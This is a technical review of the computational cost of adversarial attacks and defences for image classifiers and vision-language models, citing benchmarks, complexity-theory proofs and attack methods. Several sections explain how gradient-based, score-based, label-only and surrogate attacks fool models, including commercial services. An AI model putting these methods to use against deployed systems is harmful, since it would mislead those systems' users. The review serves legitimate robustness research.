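A 2019 method called free adversarial training extends each training step's backward pass to the image's pixels, so that one pass can update both the weights and the perturbation. It changes the weights to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it. It repeats each batch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up, and reduces the number of epochs by the same factor. With eight repeats and an eighth of the epochs, the number of weight updates is unchanged and total computation stays close to that of ordinary training. But each perturbation comes from slightly older weights, and the network goes through the full training set fewer times.

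Fast adversarial training, from *Fast is better than free*, uses a single FGSM step from a random starting point. Each training iteration takes as much computation as five forward passes, compared with 23 for ten-step PGD training and three for ordinary training. Its main danger is catastrophic overfitting.

RobustBench gives these figures for CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Training method | Network | Untouched pictures | Robust accuracy |
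|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Free | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.11 | 41.47 |
| Fast | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34 | 43.21 |

The free method's robust accuracy was about two and a half points lower than PGD's on the same network. The fast method came within a point of PGD on a smaller network, so the table understates how well it can perform. Both methods are far below the current record, which is due in large part to larger networks and generated images.

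Fast training loses more accuracy on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained this way reaches 26.24% robust accuracy, almost nine points below the most robust ResNet-50 in the RobustBench tables. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit for training robust vision models, reports a similar difference. Under AutoAttack, its ResNet-50 was 8.66 points more accurate than the fast version and 6.32 points more accurate than the free version. On unmodified images, it was more accurate by 9.48 and 5.14 points, respectively.

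Another way to save computation is to drop the attack from training and penalise large input gradients instead. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodriguez-Munoz) reports that this gave 52% robust accuracy on ImageNet with 60% of the computation of leading adversarial training with three PGD steps, which gave 56%. The gain does not seem to come merely from misleading gradients, since RobustBench lists two of these networks at 51.56% and 53.82% under AutoAttack.

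### Paying once and reusing the result

A network needs robust training only once, so the computing per developer falls if many systems can use the same network. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, make this practical. They contain an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a language model, which takes those numbers as input. A developer can make the encoder robust without changing the language model.

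McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, compared three versions of the open model LLaVA-v1.5. The original had no adversarial training. The second, FARE, replaced the image encoder with one that had received light adversarial training on ImageNet, without labels, at ε = 2/255. The third, Delta2, used adversarial training at ε = 8/255 both when the encoder was first trained on web-scale data and when the whole model was trained to follow instructions about pictures. Under attack at ε = 4/255, the three versions scored 0%, 23% and 61% on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs.

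The light version is a large improvement over no treatment, and other systems can adopt it with little compute, but it achieves less than half the gain of the heavier version. McDonald and colleagues also applied the light version to the encoder of a much larger model, InternVL 3.5, whose language part has 20 billion weights. They describe the result as the first adversarially robust vision-language model trained to reason at length. If the developer of a shared encoder publishes its weights, attackers can compute gradients through it too, so sharing reduces the compute needed for defence without increasing the compute needed for an attack.

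### Randomized smoothing

Other defences use more computation at each prediction. A mild example is MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary network with a robust one. On CIFAR-10, it labels 95.19% of unaltered images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 69.71%. It recovers most of the ordinary accuracy that robust training loses, but every prediction requires running both networks.

Randomized smoothing goes much further. It adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

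$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $f$ is the original classifier, here returning a label, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the top label has probability at least $p > 1/2$, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee covers every possible attack within $R$, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.

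The system cannot compute $p$ exactly, so it estimates it from samples, and this sampling requires the extra computation. Suppose a small preliminary sample suggests a label, and all $n$ further copies then receive that label. Then $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$ with 99.9% confidence. This bound gives the largest radius that $n$ copies can guarantee. The comparison below uses the 80 forward passes of a 40-step PGD attack on the original network as its baseline.

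| Noisy copies | Lower bound on $p$ | Largest guaranteed radius | Cost relative to a 40-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | almost zero | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 12.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 125 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 1,250 |

The classifier can return a label with confidence from ten copies that agree, but guaranteeing that label over a useful radius takes hundreds or thousands. Returns then diminish quickly, and going from 10,000 copies to 100,000 widens the radius by only 19%. At 100,000 copies each, guaranteeing about 3,500 predictions takes as much computation as training ResNet-50.

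The radius is also small by the standards of ℓ∞ attacks. With σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, 100,000 copies can guarantee an ℓ2 radius no larger than 0.95. A change of 4/255 to every value of an ImageNet picture has an ℓ2 size of about 6.1. A change of ℓ2 size 0.95, spread evenly over all 150,528 values, alters each value by less than one step of an 8-bit file. Stronger noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$, but it makes pictures harder to recognise and so tends to lower $p$.

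The original classifier has to work on noisy pictures, so developers either train it on them or use another network to clean each picture first. Zaremba and colleagues describe work from 2023 that uses ready-made image generators for the cleaning, which avoids new training but adds computation for every noisy copy. They also note that the developer has to choose the noise to suit a particular set of perturbations. Croce and colleagues normally exclude from RobustBench any defence that is randomised or runs an optimisation loop at prediction time, because such defences often just make gradients harder to use. They make an exception for defences with provable guarantees, such as smoothing.

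### Longer reasoning at prediction time

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI used more computation to let the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer before answering, with no adversarial training for the tasks studied. On many text tasks with a clear right answer, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased.

More reasoning helped much less against attacks on images. The researchers tested an image-accepting version of o1 on the Attack-Bard collection, whose perturbations of up to 16/255 come from attacks on other models. McDonald and colleagues put the attack success rate at 46% at first and 39% with the most reasoning shown. Any wrong label counted as a success, so the 39% may include some images that the model would have mislabelled without an attack. But the perturbations were not made for o1, and the experiment did not let the attacker use more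 computation in response, so an attack on o1 itself could succeed more often.

McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only if the model can still interpret the attacked picture. If the image encoder gives the language model a misleading description, the language model has little correct evidence to reason about. In one example, an attacked picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. InternVL's reasoning contained 28 mentions of the snout with the robust encoder and four with the ordinary one. The reasoning with the ordinary encoder also included a claim that the snout was absent, and it ended in a wrong answer.

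They tested the idea on the 200 Attack-Bard pictures by letting the LLaVA models write up to 500 tokens before answering, instead of at most five. Accuracy rose from 56% to 65.5% for FARE and from 62% to 73% for Delta2. The ordinary model also improved, from 38% to 44.5%, but this gain was not statistically significant by the researchers' strict threshold. With so few pictures, the difference between a gain of 6.5 points and one of 9.5 is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Results from two larger models without robust encoders are somewhat better evidence. These models gained 0.5 and 5 points on attacked pictures, and 5 and 10.5 on clean ones.

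The clearest evidence comes from white-box attacks, where the researchers counted the PGD steps needed to force a chosen wrong answer. They added computation crudely, by repeating a sentence in the prompt that told the model what to trust. At the very large perturbation budget of 64/255, five repetitions raised the average from 25 steps to 63 for Delta2, which had already been trained for robustness, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the ordinary model. Even 63 steps takes little computation.

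*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that language models became less robust with more reasoning if the intermediate steps were accessible. Zaremba and colleagues showed that an attacker can try to remove the protection by making a model reason less, although a developer can watch for unusually short reasoning.

### Which side gains more from extra computation

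Unlike the experiments above, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) increases the attacker's and the defender's computation together. It studies language models that classify text, for example as spam or not spam. The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the text and replaces them many times, using gradients to choose promising replacements. The defense is adversarial training. Each round adds 200 newly attacked texts to a pool, then trains the model on 1,000 texts from the pool and the ordinary data.

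For the spam task, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate as adversarial training continued. On a log-log plot of attack computation against training computation, the slope was below 1 for every model size, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, so the attacker gained if both sides doubled their computation. A slope of 0.5, for example, would mean that quadrupling the training computation only doubled the computation the attacker needed.

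Larger models needed fewer attacked examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. They also took more computation to attack, relative to the computation spent defending them, across the range. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, a large enough model could take more computation to attack than to defend. All the models they tested took less.

The slopes should not be applied directly to images. A text attack has to search among separate tokens, and its success rate kept rising smoothly with more rounds. An image attack adjusts continuous pixel values within a fixed budget, and PGD gains little after the first few dozen or few hundred steps. On CIFAR-10, even the most robust classifier loses about 21% of its correct answers to AutoAttack, so one can't measure the compute needed for a 2% success rate against any defence. The slopes also compare only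 rates of growth and don't account for the number of inputs over which a developer can spread the training compute.

The benefit of size seems to carry over to image classifiers, since larger networks improved robustness in both the CIFAR-10 study and AdvXL. There is less support for the idea that the defender will eventually gain an advantage. Bartoldson and colleagues' formulas include a loss that remains however much size increases, and Howe and colleagues acknowledge that vision researchers have concluded that scale alone is not a full solution.

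Researchers in both fields also find that protection weakens when the attack differs from the one used in training. Language models trained against adversarial tokens at the end of a text gained no reliable protection against such tokens at the beginning. For images, protection can also weaken when the perturbation budget is larger than in training, which was 2/255 for FARE. At 16/255, McDonald and colleagues needed an average of 18.8 PGD steps to fool FARE, compared with 5.7 for the ordinary model. At 64/255, they needed 6.7 steps for FARE and 6.2 for the ordinary model.

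## What complexity theory says about attacking and defending

The measurements so far cover particular training methods and attacks. A better training method might remove the attacker's advantage, unless defending inherently takes more computation than attacking. Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem requires from any algorithm, including those not yet invented, and researchers have used it to compare attacking with defending.

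### One bad input against every nearby input

To attack a picture $x$, someone has to find one picture within the budget that receives a different label. If $f(x, \theta)$ now stands for the label itself, the attacker's question is whether

$$\exists\, x' : \; \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; f(x', \theta) \ne f(x, \theta).$$

To make a network robust on the same picture, a developer has to find weights for which every picture within the budget is safe:

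$$\exists\, \theta \;\; \forall\, x' : \; \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x', \theta) = f(x, \theta).$$

The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all". The extra "for all" makes an answer much harder to check. An attacker can prove that an adversarial example works by handing over the altered picture, since a forward pass confirms the wrong label. There is no such simple proof that weights are robust, because the claim covers every allowed alteration of a picture. With ε = 8/255, each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture can take up to 17 levels, which allows up to about 10<sup>185,000</sup> altered versions of that picture.

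The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes" answer. In Sudoku, for example, checking a completed grid is easy even when completing it is hard. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of NP. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ contains the problems that would fall within NP if computers could answer every NP question instantly. Theorists conjecture that $\Sigma_2^P$ is strictly larger than NP, so its hardest problems would stay hard even with this help.

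Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether an adversarial perturbation exists for a ReLU classifier is NP-complete. They also proved that deciding whether any weights make the classifier robust is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, even for a single image. If $\mathrm{NP} \neq \Sigma_2^P$, as conjectured, robust training is strictly harder than attacking in the worst case.

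| Problem | Logical form | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Label a picture | none | Fast, one forward pass |
| Find an adversarial perturbation | There exists a picture | NP-complete |
| Prove that there is none | For all pictures | coNP-complete, the mirror image of NP |
| Find weights that are robust on one picture | There exist weights such that, for all pictures | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |

### Turning logic puzzles into classifiers

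The proofs work by building ReLU networks that evaluate logical formulas. Consider the formula

$$(a \text{ or } b \text{ or } c) \;\text{ and }\; (\text{not } a \text{ or not } b \text{ or } c),$$

where each letter is either true or false. Deciding whether any combination of values makes a formula of this type true is a classic NP-complete problem called 3SAT. Marro and Lombardi convert such a formula into a classifier as follows:

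1. The network has one input per letter. A value above 0.5 counts as true, and any other value counts as false.
2. Every value in the original input is 0.5 and the budget is also 0.5, so an attacker can choose any values from 0 to 1.
3. ReLU units evaluate the formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" is 1 − a, "a and b" is a step that switches on when a + b reaches 2, and "a or b" is a step that switches on when it reaches 1.
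4. The network gives the original input the label 0. It gives any other input the label 1 if the formula is true for it, and 0 otherwise.

An adversarial perturbation then exists exactly when the formula has a solution. In the example, changing (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0, 0) makes a true and the other letters false, which satisfies both brackets and flips the label. An attack that always gave the right answer quickly on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly.

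The proof for robust training encodes some of a Boolean formula's variables in the weights and the others in the pixels. Robust weights exist exactly when some setting of the variables in the weights keeps the formula false however the attacker changes the pixels. Deciding whether such a setting exists is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete.

The construction also restricts the developer's choice of weights, allowing only 0s and 1s for the stored letters. Without some restriction, the developer could choose a network that gives every picture the same label, which is perfectly robust and takes no effort to find. In practice, the need for accuracy on ordinary pictures rules out such a network.

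### Why an NP-hard problem can be cheap in practice

The theorem concerns exact attacks, which find an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists. PGD and the other attacks in common use are heuristic. They can miss a perturbation that exists, but they usually find one, and that is usually enough for an attacker. The attacks in earlier sections can therefore fool ResNet-50 in a fraction of a second without contradicting these results.

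The theorem also concerns the worst case over all ReLU networks, including those that encode logic puzzles. The step functions in those networks are flat almost everywhere, so the input gradient is usually zero and PGD cannot use it to choose a direction. Ordinary trained classifiers respond almost linearly to small changes in the input, so a few gradient steps are effective.

Worst-case hardness is also an unreliable guide to how hard training is in practice. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that even ordinary training of ReLU networks is complete for the class ∃ℝ, which contains NP. Developers still train such networks routinely, because they need good weights, not the best possible ones. The same paper points out that a $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problem may have easy instances, so robust training on photographs could be feasible. Marro and Lombardi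 accept that their result covers only the worst case, but they still expect a practical difference, because problems of the form "there exists, for all" are much harder for existing solvers than plain "there exists" problems.

Exactness matters more to a defender who wants a guarantee that no perturbation exists. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), programs that verify robustness either produce approximate bounds or use more computation to produce a complete answer.

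Marro and Lombardi measured how far heuristic attacks fall short of exact ones. They trained nine small networks on handwritten digits and nine on CIFAR-10, with about 1,900 to 80,000 weights each, and attacked roughly 2,250 pictures from each dataset. For each picture, they kept the smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbation found by seven methods: FGSM, iterative FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, an attack by Brendel and Bethge, and random noise. They then computed the true minimum with an exact solver, MIPVerify.

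| | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the true minimum, fast settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |
| Average overestimate, slow settings | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Worst average for any one network, fast settings | 9.50% | 4.18% |
| Pictures within 1/255 of the true minimum, fast settings | 77.8% | 98.7% |
| Pictures left out because the solver did not confirm a minimum | 11.95% | 16.30% |

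The fast settings took about eight hours on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. The slow settings and the exact solver together took about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster, including test runs. For these networks, a fast heuristic attack came close to the exact answer, which took far more computation to confirm.

The heuristic attacks may have done worse on the omitted pictures, so the averages could make the attacks look somewhat better than they are. The networks are also tiny. For one CIFAR-10 network with 11,330 weights, the solver confirmed the minimum for just 56% of pictures, even with a limit of two hours for each main run. ResNet-50 has about 2,200 times as many weights, so the same comparison is unlikely to be practical for it.

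### Counter-Attack

The $\Sigma_2^P$ result applies to a developer who must fix robust weights before seeing any attack. Marro and Lombardi showed that a defence can reverse the asymmetry if it works at prediction time. Their method, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on every incoming picture. If any change within ε would alter the label, the system flags the picture and either rejects it or passes it to a slower, more reliable judge, such as a person. Otherwise it returns the label.

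The guarantee holds because distance is symmetric. If an attacker changes $x$ into $x'$ within the budget and the label changes, then $x$ is also within the budget of $x'$ and has a different label. The check on $x'$ therefore finds $x$ or another such picture, and flags $x'$.

For example, suppose a classifier takes a single number and labels it "positive" above 0.5, and ε = 0.1. An attacker who changes 0.55 to 0.48 gets a wrong label from the classifier, but Counter-Attack flags 0.48 because 0.55 is within 0.1 of it and has a different label. An attacker who can change the input by up to 0.2 can change 0.55 to 0.35. No number within 0.1 of 0.35 is labelled "positive", so the system accepts it and returns the wrong label.

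To succeed with a larger budget, the attacker must find a wrongly labelled picture whose whole neighbourhood has the same wrong label. This problem has the "there exists, for all" form. Marro and Lombardi proved that it is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, while running the defence is only NP-hard, but they expect the attack to be easy in practice when the attacker's budget is much larger than ε.

The protection takes a lot of computation because the system must solve an NP-hard problem for every prediction. It also requires a fairly robust underlying classifier. In the one-number example, Counter-Attack flags every unaltered input close to 0.5. At ε = 4/255, AutoAttack makes an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify practically every picture, so Counter-Attack would flag practically every picture that the network labels correctly. With the most robust ResNet-50 in the RobustBench tables, it could return a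 correct label for at most 34.96% of unaltered pictures. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering can still succeed by causing a flag.

A developer could replace the exact attack with a heuristic one. With 40 steps of PGD, each prediction would take 81 forward passes instead of one, about the same as the attack it guards against. Every flag would still be justified, because PGD would have found a real change of label. But the absence of a flag would not prove that no such change exists, and an attacker could look for wrongly labelled pictures that the check fails to flag.

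Marro and Lombardi suggest correcting for the regular overestimates they measured. If the heuristic distances are typically 5% too high, the system can flag pictures with a measured distance of up to 8.4/255 to catch those with a true distance of up to 8/255. But they tested this on ordinary pictures, and the error may be larger on pictures an attacker has designed to mislead the check.

### Robust classifiers that exist but are too hard to find

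A separate line of research asks whether a developer can learn a robust classifier from data at all. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, listed four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable:

- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too much training data.
- The data is sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
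- Researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

They consider human vision evidence that a robust classifier exists. They also proved a result suggesting that a shortage of data is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If a robust classifier is on a finite list of candidates, a learner can find one almost as robust by testing every candidate on the training pictures. The number of pictures needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so for 2<sup>1,000</sup> candidates it is proportional to 1,000. However, the learner has to test all of the candidates, which is about 10<sup>301</sup> classifiers.

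The researchers constructed an artificial task to show that computation can be the obstacle. A simple linear classifier does well on the task's ordinary inputs, and a moderate number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier. But the computation needed to find even a slightly robust one grows exponentially with the number of input values. This holds for every algorithm that learns only from averages over the data, including the usual forms of gradient descent.

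The inputs in this task look like random noise, except in a few hidden directions along which the two categories are far apart. The researchers designed the categories so that their averages, spreads and many finer statistics match those of the noise. An algorithm that uses only averages therefore has almost no information about where the hidden directions lie.

They also built a task that no efficient algorithm can learn, provided that a standard cryptographic assumption holds. The learner has to distinguish random strings from the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long string that looks random. Random strings are almost always far from every possible output, so a very robust classifier exists, and someone with the generator's secret key can run it efficiently. An efficient algorithm that learned the task from examples would break the generator,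 which the assumption rules out.

Neither task resembles recognising photographs, so these results show that a computational barrier is possible but not that image classifiers face one. Progress since 2019 suggests that part of the problem was a lack of good methods and scale. Bubeck and colleagues reported that year that the best defence on CIFAR-10 had below 50% accuracy under attack, and the record is now 73.71%. A computational barrier could still prevent further progress.

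Computational hardness can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs classifiers that an attacker with unlimited computation can fool, but that an attacker with realistic limits almost never can. Each input must carry a digital signature, which an attacker with realistic limits cannot forge after altering the input. This could protect pictures that a trusted source has signed, but not a camera pointed at an object that the attacker has altered.

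### A transferable attack or a defence

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved a result about all learnable classification tasks, not just specially constructed ones. It gives one side a budget of $S$ and the other a budget of about $\sqrt{S}$, measured by the number of logic gates in a circuit that does the computation. If circuits of size about $\sqrt{S}$ can learn the task, at least one of the following exists:

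- An attack of size about $S$ that produces inputs which every defender of size below about $\sqrt{S}$ often gets wrong and cannot reliably tell from natural inputs. This is a transferable attack in a strong sense, because the attacker never sees the defender's model.
- A defence of size about $S$ that works against every attacker of size below about $\sqrt{S}$. The defender publishes an accurate model and a rule for flagging suspicious inputs. Each attacker either fails to cause many errors or triggers flags at a different rate from natural inputs.

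The proof treats the contest as a game in which the defender scores for labelling inputs correctly and for distinguishing attacks from natural inputs. Each side can choose among all circuits of size about $\sqrt{S}$. By a classic theorem of game theory, each side has a best random mixture of circuits, and a later result shows that some mixture of about $\sqrt{S}$ circuits is nearly optimal. Running about $\sqrt{S}$ circuits of size about $\sqrt{S}$ takes about $S$ gates, which explains the quadratic gap. If the game favours the attacker, the attacker's mixture is the transferable attack.

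If the defender has the advantage, the defender publishes an ordinary trained model and keeps a mixture of defending circuits for checking inputs. During training, the defender privately tosses a coin to decide whether to flag the inputs that the mixture marks as suspicious or those that the mixture and the model label differently. Each input has only one correct label, so when the two labels differ, at least one is wrong.

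The theorem's assumptions differ from the usual setting for adversarial perturbations. The attacker may submit any input, not just a picture within ε of a natural one. Every possible input must have one correct label, even random noise, which has no obvious label. The defender may flag inputs as well as label them.

The guarantees can also be weak. If the task is learnable with an error rate of 1%, the transferable attack causes errors on at least 10% of its inputs. The defence either keeps errors below 25% or produces a difference in flag rates that may be as small as one in 20,000.

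The theorem's budgets are far larger than those of real attacks. Training an ordinary ResNet-50 takes about 2.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and the square of this is about 8 × 10<sup>36</sup>. This is only a rough illustration, because gates are not FLOP and the theorem includes logarithmic factors. The squared figure is about eight million times the 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for human-level robustness on CIFAR-10. The theorem's attacker uses far more computation than training does, whereas a 40-step PGD attack uses 4.3 million times less than training, so the theorem does not explain why real attacks need so little computation.

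An earlier paper, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024), allowed a third possibility, a hidden watermark that lets developers prove a model is theirs. It offered a rule of thumb that whenever a defence exists, a defender needs no more than a budget of about $T^2$ against an attacker with a budget of $T$. But the later theorem requires $\sqrt{S}$ to be large enough to learn the task, so the defender's budget that it shows to be enough is at least about the square of the computation needed for learning, however little the attacker uses.

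Gluch and colleagues give examples of both outcomes. In their example of a task with a transferable attack, each natural input contains a public encryption key, a bit and an encrypted copy of that bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, which a classifier can read from the unencrypted copy. The attacker encrypts one random bit and writes an independent random bit beside it. Without the secret key, no efficient defender can predict the label noticeably better than chance or detect that the input is unusual.

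One task that has a defence is labelling whole numbers 0 below an unknown threshold and 1 from the threshold upwards. If the largest training example labelled 0 is 412 and the smallest labelled 1 is 430, the defender flags numbers from 413 to 429 and can label the rest with certainty. This works however much computation the attacker has. The 2024 paper proved more generally that a defence exists whenever the possible labelling rules are simple enough, as measured by their VC dimension. The theorem proves only that a suitable attack or defence exists. It does not show which outcome applies to photographs or give a practical way to find the attack or defence.

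Gluch and colleagues also studied generative tasks, in which an input can have many valid answers. Under cryptographic assumptions, they constructed a task in which a defender that does further computation after receiving the input can withstand attackers that would defeat any fixed model with the same training budget. This supports the idea behind Zaremba and colleagues' experiments, which let models reason for longer before answering. Classification does not have the same separation between fixed and active defences, because a defender can get a similar benefit by putting the extra computation into the flagging rule.

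## The cost of attacking without the model's weights

Many deployed classifiers run on a company's own servers, where outsiders can only submit pictures and see the outputs. An attacker in this position can't run a backward pass but, if the service returns scores, could in principle estimate the input gradient one pixel value at a time. The attacker records the loss for the original picture, changes one value slightly, records the loss again and divides the change in the loss by the change in the value. Doing this for every value of a 224 × 224 colour picture takes 150,528 evaluations, plus one for the original. With the weights, one forward and one backward pass give the same derivatives, because of the cheap gradient principle.

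Access to the weights cuts the computation for a gradient by a factor of about 75,000. Without the weights, a 40-step attack would take about 6 million forward passes instead of 80. Training a ResNet-50 would then take only 57 times as much computation as one attack, instead of 4.3 million times. Practical attacks avoid most of this work by using a rough estimate of the gradient, searching without one, or taking the gradient from another model.

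The service's hardware runs the forward pass for every query, while the attacker pays fees, waits for responses and risks detection. Gasnikov and colleagues explain that the theory of black-box optimisation counts calls to an "oracle", which may return only a function's value or its gradient as well, and leaves out the arithmetic behind each call. For attacks on a remote service, the number of calls is usually a better measure of cost than FLOP.

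### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attack can work with inaccurate derivatives as long as they give a direction that raises the loss. The natural evolution strategies attack (NES), which Andrew Ilyas and others introduced for images in 2018, estimates such a direction from random samples. A common form of the estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x-\sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\,u_i,$$

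where each $u_i$ is a list of random numbers, one per pixel value, and $\sigma$ is a small distance. The fraction measures how steeply the loss rises along $u_i$. Multiplying it by $u_i$ and averaging gives a list that equals the true gradient on average, provided the loss is nearly linear over the distance $\sigma$. As Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, describe it, NES then uses the estimate in PGD.

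Estimating an ImageNet classifier's gradient from 100 random directions takes 200 queries, and the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is only about 0.026, where 1 would mean the same direction. This is still ten times the typical figure for a single random direction. Over many steps, the errors tend to cancel because they are independent, while the components along the true gradient add up.

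Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that needs no gradient, randomly changes squares of pixels, using smaller squares as it proceeds. In untargeted attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, with ε of about 8/255, it used 5,000 queries per picture and left robust accuracy about eight percentage points higher than APGD did using the model's weights.

A newer approach gets more information from each score. Suwandi and Yin (2026), in *GRAPE*, fit a statistical model to all the values returned so far and use it to estimate the gradient and the uncertainty of that estimate. Their method spends some queries on reducing the uncertainty, then picks the direction in which the function it is minimising is expected to fall most, assuming that it falls at all. In one of their examples, two directions each have a 97.7% chance of leading downhill, so choosing by probability alone would treat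 them as equal, but the expected slope is 2.05 along one and 0.21 along the other. In black-box attacks, GRAPE was on average 5.4 times as fast as the methods they compared it with.

A developer can make score-based attacks harder by rounding the scores or adding noise to them, as Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) note in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. A service can also return only the predicted label.

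### Searching with labels alone

A label doesn't change gradually, so a small step usually gives no sign of progress. Label-only attacks get around this by measuring a distance. For a direction $v$, the distance to the nearest wrong label is

$$g(v) = \min\{\,r > 0 : \arg\max_c f_c(x + r v, \theta) \ne y\,\}.$$

The attacker can use binary search to find the distance along the direction $v$ at which the label changes, testing the midpoint of an interval and then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change. Ten queries determine this distance to within about a thousandth of the starting interval. The attacker then adjusts $v$ and keeps the new direction if the distance is shorter.

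RayS, an attack from 2020, searches only directions in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, as in FGSM. It flips the signs of these changes in whole blocks of pixels, then in smaller blocks. Working in blocks matters because guessing whole patterns of signs at random would be impractical. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on how many random guesses are enough to find a direction with a cosine of 0.1 to the true gradient. For a 50% chance of success on CIFAR-10, the bound is about 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> guesses, if a constant in it equals 1.

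Attacks now need far fewer queries than they used to. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the first label-only attack, Boundary Attack, needed over 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably. In the paper's test of untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, RayS (2020) took a median of 328 queries to reach a median perturbation of 8/255, while HopSkipJump (2020) took 3,591.

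Liu and colleagues reduced the count further with DPAttack, which chooses its starting direction from the frequency patterns in the picture and searches in blocks that follow the pattern of that direction. The table gives percentage success rates for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet pictures and ε = 0.05 (nearly 13/255). ADBA was the strongest earlier method in most of their tests.

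| Query limit per picture | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 55.0 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 66.0 |
| 500 | 20.5 | 70.5 | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 97.5 |
| 3,000 | 23.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

With the 3,000-query limit, DPAttack succeeded after an average of 180 queries and a median of 39. An average of 180 forward passes takes only about twice as much computation as a 40-step attack that uses the weights. For this kind of target, training a ResNet-50 therefore still takes about 1.9 million times as much computation as one attack, even when the attacker can't see the weights or the scores.

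The result depends on the large query budget, the ordinary network and the untargeted goal. Against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, the same version of DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of pictures within 1,000 queries. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that targeted attacks are harder and that their starting direction may not help much in reaching a chosen category.

In tests on four commercial image-labelling services at ε = 0.05, DPAttack changed the label for 75% to 100% of pictures, depending on the service, with an average of about 20 queries per success. ADBA succeeded on 33% to 83%. These rates may overstate the harm, because an ordinary photograph can have several reasonable labels and the attacks only had to change the one the service ranked first.

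### Attacking a surrogate

An attacker can avoid nearly all queries to the target by running a white-box attack on a surrogate model and submitting the resulting image to the target. The attack can transfer because separately trained networks often depend on the same fragile features. A 40-step attack on one surrogate takes the attacker about as much computation as 80 forward passes, and the target runs one forward pass.

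The computation needed for a surrogate depends on how the attacker obtains it. Training one from scratch takes as much computation as training any other classifier of its size, and Lee and colleagues add that the training data must closely resemble the target's. The attacker can instead distil the surrogate by training it to copy the target's answers, an approach Nicolas Papernot and colleagues developed in 2016. This removes the need to find labels but requires a query for every picture labelled. An attacker who downloads a trained model needs neither the training run nor the queries.

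The table compares the fixed compute required for a ResNet-50 surrogate. The distilled version starts from published weights and trains for 10 epochs on 10,000 pictures. That number of pictures is illustrative and may be too small to copy a particular target well.

| Surrogate | Queries to the target before the attack | Attacker's training computation, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0 | 346 million |
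| Distilled, starting from published weights | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| Downloaded and used unchanged | 0 | 0 |

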